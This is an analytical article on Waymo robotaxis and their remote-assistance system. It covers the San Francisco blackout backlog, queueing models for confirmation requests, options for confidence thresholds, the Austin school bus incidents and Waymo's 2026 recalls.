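Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where each vehicle stops and then takes its turn. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that a car may occasionally request a confirmation check first. The car then waits until a remote assistant answers. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution when its service was small, and they had worked in smaller outages.

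Waymo (2026) gave this timeline to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates its taxi service:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Noon | The first signals fail, and the cars have no notable trouble with them |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts returning cars to the depot because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise well above the usual level, and answers slow down |
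| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends the service and speeds up efforts to park or recall the cars |
| Next day | Service resumes, except where the power is still out |

Mary Ellen Carroll, the city's emergency management director, gave a different account of the early hours at a hearing in March 2026, saying that problems with the cars began almost immediately, The Voice of San Francisco reports. Her staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold. A city supervisor contrasted that wait with the 30 seconds that state law allows.

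Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the commission's definition of being unable to proceed without outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself, so most would fall outside the state's newer category of immobilised vehicles. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve the car in at least 63 cases. It also reports that Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

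Waymo emphasises that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, so they could usually handle one, but the count doesn't measure how long they took. If all 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer had happened at dark signals, more than a fifth of the crossings could have involved such a wait. The true share is probably lower because, according to Waymo, the total includes stops caused by congestion and other drivers.

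On 9 January, a Waymo representative refused to give the commission these numbers, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Waymo disclosed the number of stops three weeks later, but at the March hearing it still declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic.

### Why one outage overwhelms a fleet

Suppose each car in a fleet of 1,000 needs help 1% of the time. If the causes are unrelated, such as parked vans and confusing junctions, about ten cars need help at any moment, and more than 20 need it less than 0.2% of the time. But if the entire 1% comes from blackouts that affect every car, no car needs help 99% of the time and all 1,000 need it the other 1%. Each car's record looks the same in both cases, so a threshold can appear to work when tested on one car at a time and still fail across the fleet.

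The number of assistants a company needs depends on how often its cars send requests. If 1,000 cars each send one request an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds, the requests keep about eight assistants busy, so 20 on duty are more than enough. If a blackout makes each car send six requests an hour, the company needs 50 assistants. With only 20, it can answer 40 requests a minute while 100 arrive, so at first the backlog grows by 60 cars a minute.

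The growth then slows, because a waiting car asks nothing new. With W cars waiting, the other 1,000 − W each ask a question every ten minutes, so the backlog changes each minute by

0.1 × (1,000 − W) − 40.

This reaches zero when W is 600. Starting from an empty queue, the backlog after t minutes is about 600 × (1 − e^(−t/10)):

| Minutes after the surge begins | Cars waiting | Wait for a new question |
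|---|---|---|
| 5 | 236 | 6 minutes |
| 10 | 379 | 9 minutes |
| 30 | 570 | 14 minutes |
| Eventually | 600 | 15 minutes |

Most of the damage happens in the first half hour. If the request rate then returns to normal, the assistants need about 20 more minutes to clear the queue. The damage would be worse on real streets, because a waiting car also blocks the cars behind it.

The staff shortage in San Francisco is harder to explain from the published figures. Waymo has about 70 remote assistants in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Even if all 7,000 crossings had required a 30-second answer, 70 people could have handled them in 50 minutes. Perhaps few of the assistants were on duty, answers took much longer than 30 seconds, or the cars asked many other questions. The assistants also had to help Waymo's cars in other cities.

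In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith suggests that a poor system for sorting and assigning remote requests may be another cause of the delays. He has seen companies with such systems, which can make delays much longer than the staff shortage alone would. He also noticed in pictures from the blackout that some Waymo cars were blocking others. Answering questions in the order they arrive would waste time in such a jam, because a car can't use its permission to go until the one ahead has moved. Waymo has since told the city that it created a system for prioritising problems.

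### When to take cars off the road

Philip Koopman, the safety expert who analysed the Cruise crash, told Fortune that the blackout exposed an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended its service as soon as the cars began having trouble.

The queue example supports him. Once the backlog levels off, only 400 of the 1,000 cars are moving, about the number that 20 assistants could have supported without a backlog. Parking the other 600 would have allowed the same amount of driving and blocked far fewer lanes. In Waymo's timeline, about 55 minutes passed between the surge in requests and the suspension.

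But suspending a service takes time. Sam Cooper, who manages incident response at Waymo, told the hearing that the company didn't cancel trips immediately because its protocol is to get passengers to their destinations safely. Cars returning to a depot may also have to cross dark signals. An earlier suspension would have shortened the disruption but not prevented it, and it would have needed a trigger that worked within minutes. Waymo has added an automatic alert for sudden increases in requests about failed signals.

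Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, disputed that the blackout was unusual. "California loses power all the time," she says in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*. She and Koopman also want operators to meet extra permit requirements once their fleets exceed a certain size, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*. This makes sense because a shared cause can stop more cars in a larger fleet, even if each car is just as reliable. Waymo had more than 2,500 cars at the time of the blackout and 4,488 by November 2026.

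### Ways to shorten the queue

A company can hire more assistants, set a default action for when nobody answers, or have cars send fewer requests when the queue is long. The table applies each remedy to the example of 1,000 cars that each face an uncertain situation six times an hour. It assumes that the car could safely have gone ahead in 99% of these situations and should have waited in 1%. The first two rows also assume that the assistants always answer correctly.

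| Remedy | Cars waiting | Doubtful crossings an hour without an answer | Crossings an hour when the car should have waited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 assistants, no other change | 600 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 assistants | About 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 assistants, cars go after two minutes | About 180 | About 2,500 | 25 |
| 20 assistants, cars ask only in the most doubtful third of cases | About 20 | About 3,900 | 10 to 39 |

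Keeping spare staff adds the least risk on the road, but on an ordinary day about 50 of the 60 assistants would have nothing to do. A company could train people from other departments to step in, although someone who rarely does the job may make more mistakes. Even if the 20 regular assistants halved their answer time, they could handle only 80 questions a minute, fewer than the 100 that arrive at the start, and they would probably make more mistakes by hurrying.

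Staff also can't help if the cars can't reach them. Some experts at first suspected that the blackout had cut the cars' cellular links, but Waymo later blamed the backlog. Koopman's main worry is an earthquake, which could break the links and fill the streets with debris at the same time.

A rule for unanswered requests works even without a connection. In the third row, the car treats the signal as a four-way stop after two minutes. But this rule ignores how doubtful the car is, so a car that is nearly sure and one that can't make sense of the junction both go after two minutes. The car could pull over instead, but it would need a free space and might have to cross the junction to find one.

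Smith argues that how a car behaves while it waits matters for how regulators classify it. If the car simply pauses in an active lane where a human driver wouldn't, he considers it arguably a Level 3 system, which relies on a person to take over, rather than the Level 4 system Waymo describes. He wants the definition of a minimal risk condition to include a minimum standard, so that stopping just anywhere doesn't qualify.

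With a queue-dependent threshold, a car must be more doubtful before it asks when the wait is longer. In the fourth row, cars skip more questions than under the two-minute rule, but they skip the least doubtful ones. If the failure score ranks the cases well, perhaps only a quarter of 1% of the skipped ones are dangerous, which gives about 10 bad crossings an hour instead of 25. If the ranking is no better than chance, there are 39. The ranking is likely to get worse in a blackout, because designers calibrate scores mostly on ordinary traffic, without crowds of drivers improvising at junctions where the signals are out.

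Such a threshold needs an upper limit because the cost rule alone can raise it too far. Suppose a car normally asks when the chance of a bad crossing exceeds 1%, and doubling the wait makes asking twice as bad. If the wait grows from 30 seconds to 15 minutes, the rule raises the threshold to 30%. No company should let a car cross at a 29% risk because its assistants are busy. Above a fixed limit, the car should pull over or stay where it is, however long the queue. The threshold should also come down slowly after a surge, since lowering it at once would bring all the questions back.

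### Waymo's software change

Waymo chose a narrower remedy that now lets its staff mark a region as having a blackout and sends that information to the cars inside it. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, told the March hearing that cars at dark signals in such a region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

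This is better than raising the threshold generally because it removes the reason for the doubt, and the cars can still ask about everything else. A single dark signal may be a camera error, but a power cut explains hundreds of them in one district. Waymo hasn't published a failure score or threshold for these requests, so outsiders can't tell whether it changed one as well.

The change removes a check at intersections where conditions may be unusual. During the blackout, police directed traffic by hand at some of them, and a car that treats such an intersection as a four-way stop has to detect the officer without help. The change also applies only to power cuts. Smoke, flooding or an earthquake could make the whole fleet uncertain, and Waymo would again depend on its alert and its staff.

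Another option is to let one answer serve several cars. A resident told Fortune that five Waymo cars were crowding the intersection outside his home. An assistant could confirm once that the signal there was dark and send the answer to all five, but a wrong answer would also reach all five. Each car would still have to determine on its own when the way was clear.

### A wrong answer in Austin

In one known case, a remote assistant gave a Waymo car the wrong answer. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car was driving empty in Austin, Texas, on the morning of 12 January 2026. It was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in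 Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past while the arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, but there was no crash.

The car's threshold for asking worked in this case, since the car stopped in time and asked the right question. The failure came from assuming that the person would answer correctly. KnowNo's success guarantee for kitchen robots depends on the same assumption. The NTSB's preliminary report doesn't explain why the agent made the mistake, so it isn't evidence of alarm fatigue or overwork.

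A car doesn't have to treat an answer as certain. Suppose its own sensors put the chance that the bus's signals are active at 90%, and agents answer such questions correctly 98% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is

(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) = 0.155.

A risk of more than 15% is far too high for driving past children, so the car should stay where it is and ask someone else. A wrong "Yes" only keeps the car waiting until the bus leaves, but a wrong "No" could kill a child. Waymo could therefore require a second agent to agree before a car passes a possible school bus. If each agent was wrong 2% of the time and their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong once in 2,500 questions. The real improvement would be smaller, because two people shown the same unclear picture may make the same mistake. Asking a second agent would also add to the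 queue, but questions about school buses are much rarer than questions about signals in a blackout.

Remote assistants don't explain most of the earlier incidents in federal documents. By November 2025, Austin's school district had documented 19 cases in which Waymo cars illegally passed its buses, according to *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from the regulator's Topka (2025). Waymo explained 12 traffic citations between 25 September and 14 November in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). According to Waymo, its cars had a feature to keep them from getting in the way of buses and other priority vehicles. After a software release changed how the cars predicted other vehicles' behaviour, a car that had stopped or was stopping for a school bus could classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on.

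Waymo changed that priority in an update to all affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025 and filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles in December. The January incident happened after the update, and the federal documents don't attribute it to the old fault. The NTSB also lists another incident, on 14 January, involving a bus for children with special needs, but its preliminary report doesn't state whether anyone answered a question from that car. Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports another case on 25 March.

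Koopman notes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Waymo refused the school district's request to stop driving during pick-up and drop-off times, and asks what evidence of repeated traffic violations should make an operator take its cars off the road. A company could set a limit on violations in advance, as it does for a single car's failure score. Complying with the district's request would have been a small burden, since it covered only a few hours of the day.

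Both federal investigations are still open, and the NTSB hasn't determined a probable cause. NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles on 6 November 2026 to find out whether the update was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished the update, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). That is a strong reason to doubt the update, but the later incidents may have had other causes, including more wrong answers from assistants. Waymo says it has improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and has received no citations since March.

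### The recalls of November 2026

A confirmation threshold can't help if the car doesn't recognise that it has a reason to stop. Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November 2026 over cars that failed to stop or stay stopped. Each covers all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

One recall concerns closed freeway lanes. Waymo cars were involved in eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, with no collisions or injuries. In a separate incident, a car tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. California's DMV then called Waymo's driverless cars an imminent hazard and banned them from the state's freeways, and the company stopped using freeways nationwide.

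Waymo had already filed a recall over freeway construction zones in July. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives two possible causes: the software put too much weight on avoiding other freeway hazards, or it failed to recognise the construction zone. Neither cause is a badly chosen threshold for stopping or asking. If a car doesn't recognise the zone, its failure score may stay too low to trigger a request, even with a very sensitive threshold.

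The other recall concerns intersections where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. Published accounts of this recall don't mention a threshold either. A sensible rule would be for the car to keep following the officer's last signal until it detects a new one, even if it loses sight of the officer.

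Waymo finished the update for hand signals on 6 November, before it filed the recall. It is still working on the update for closed lanes and is keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime.
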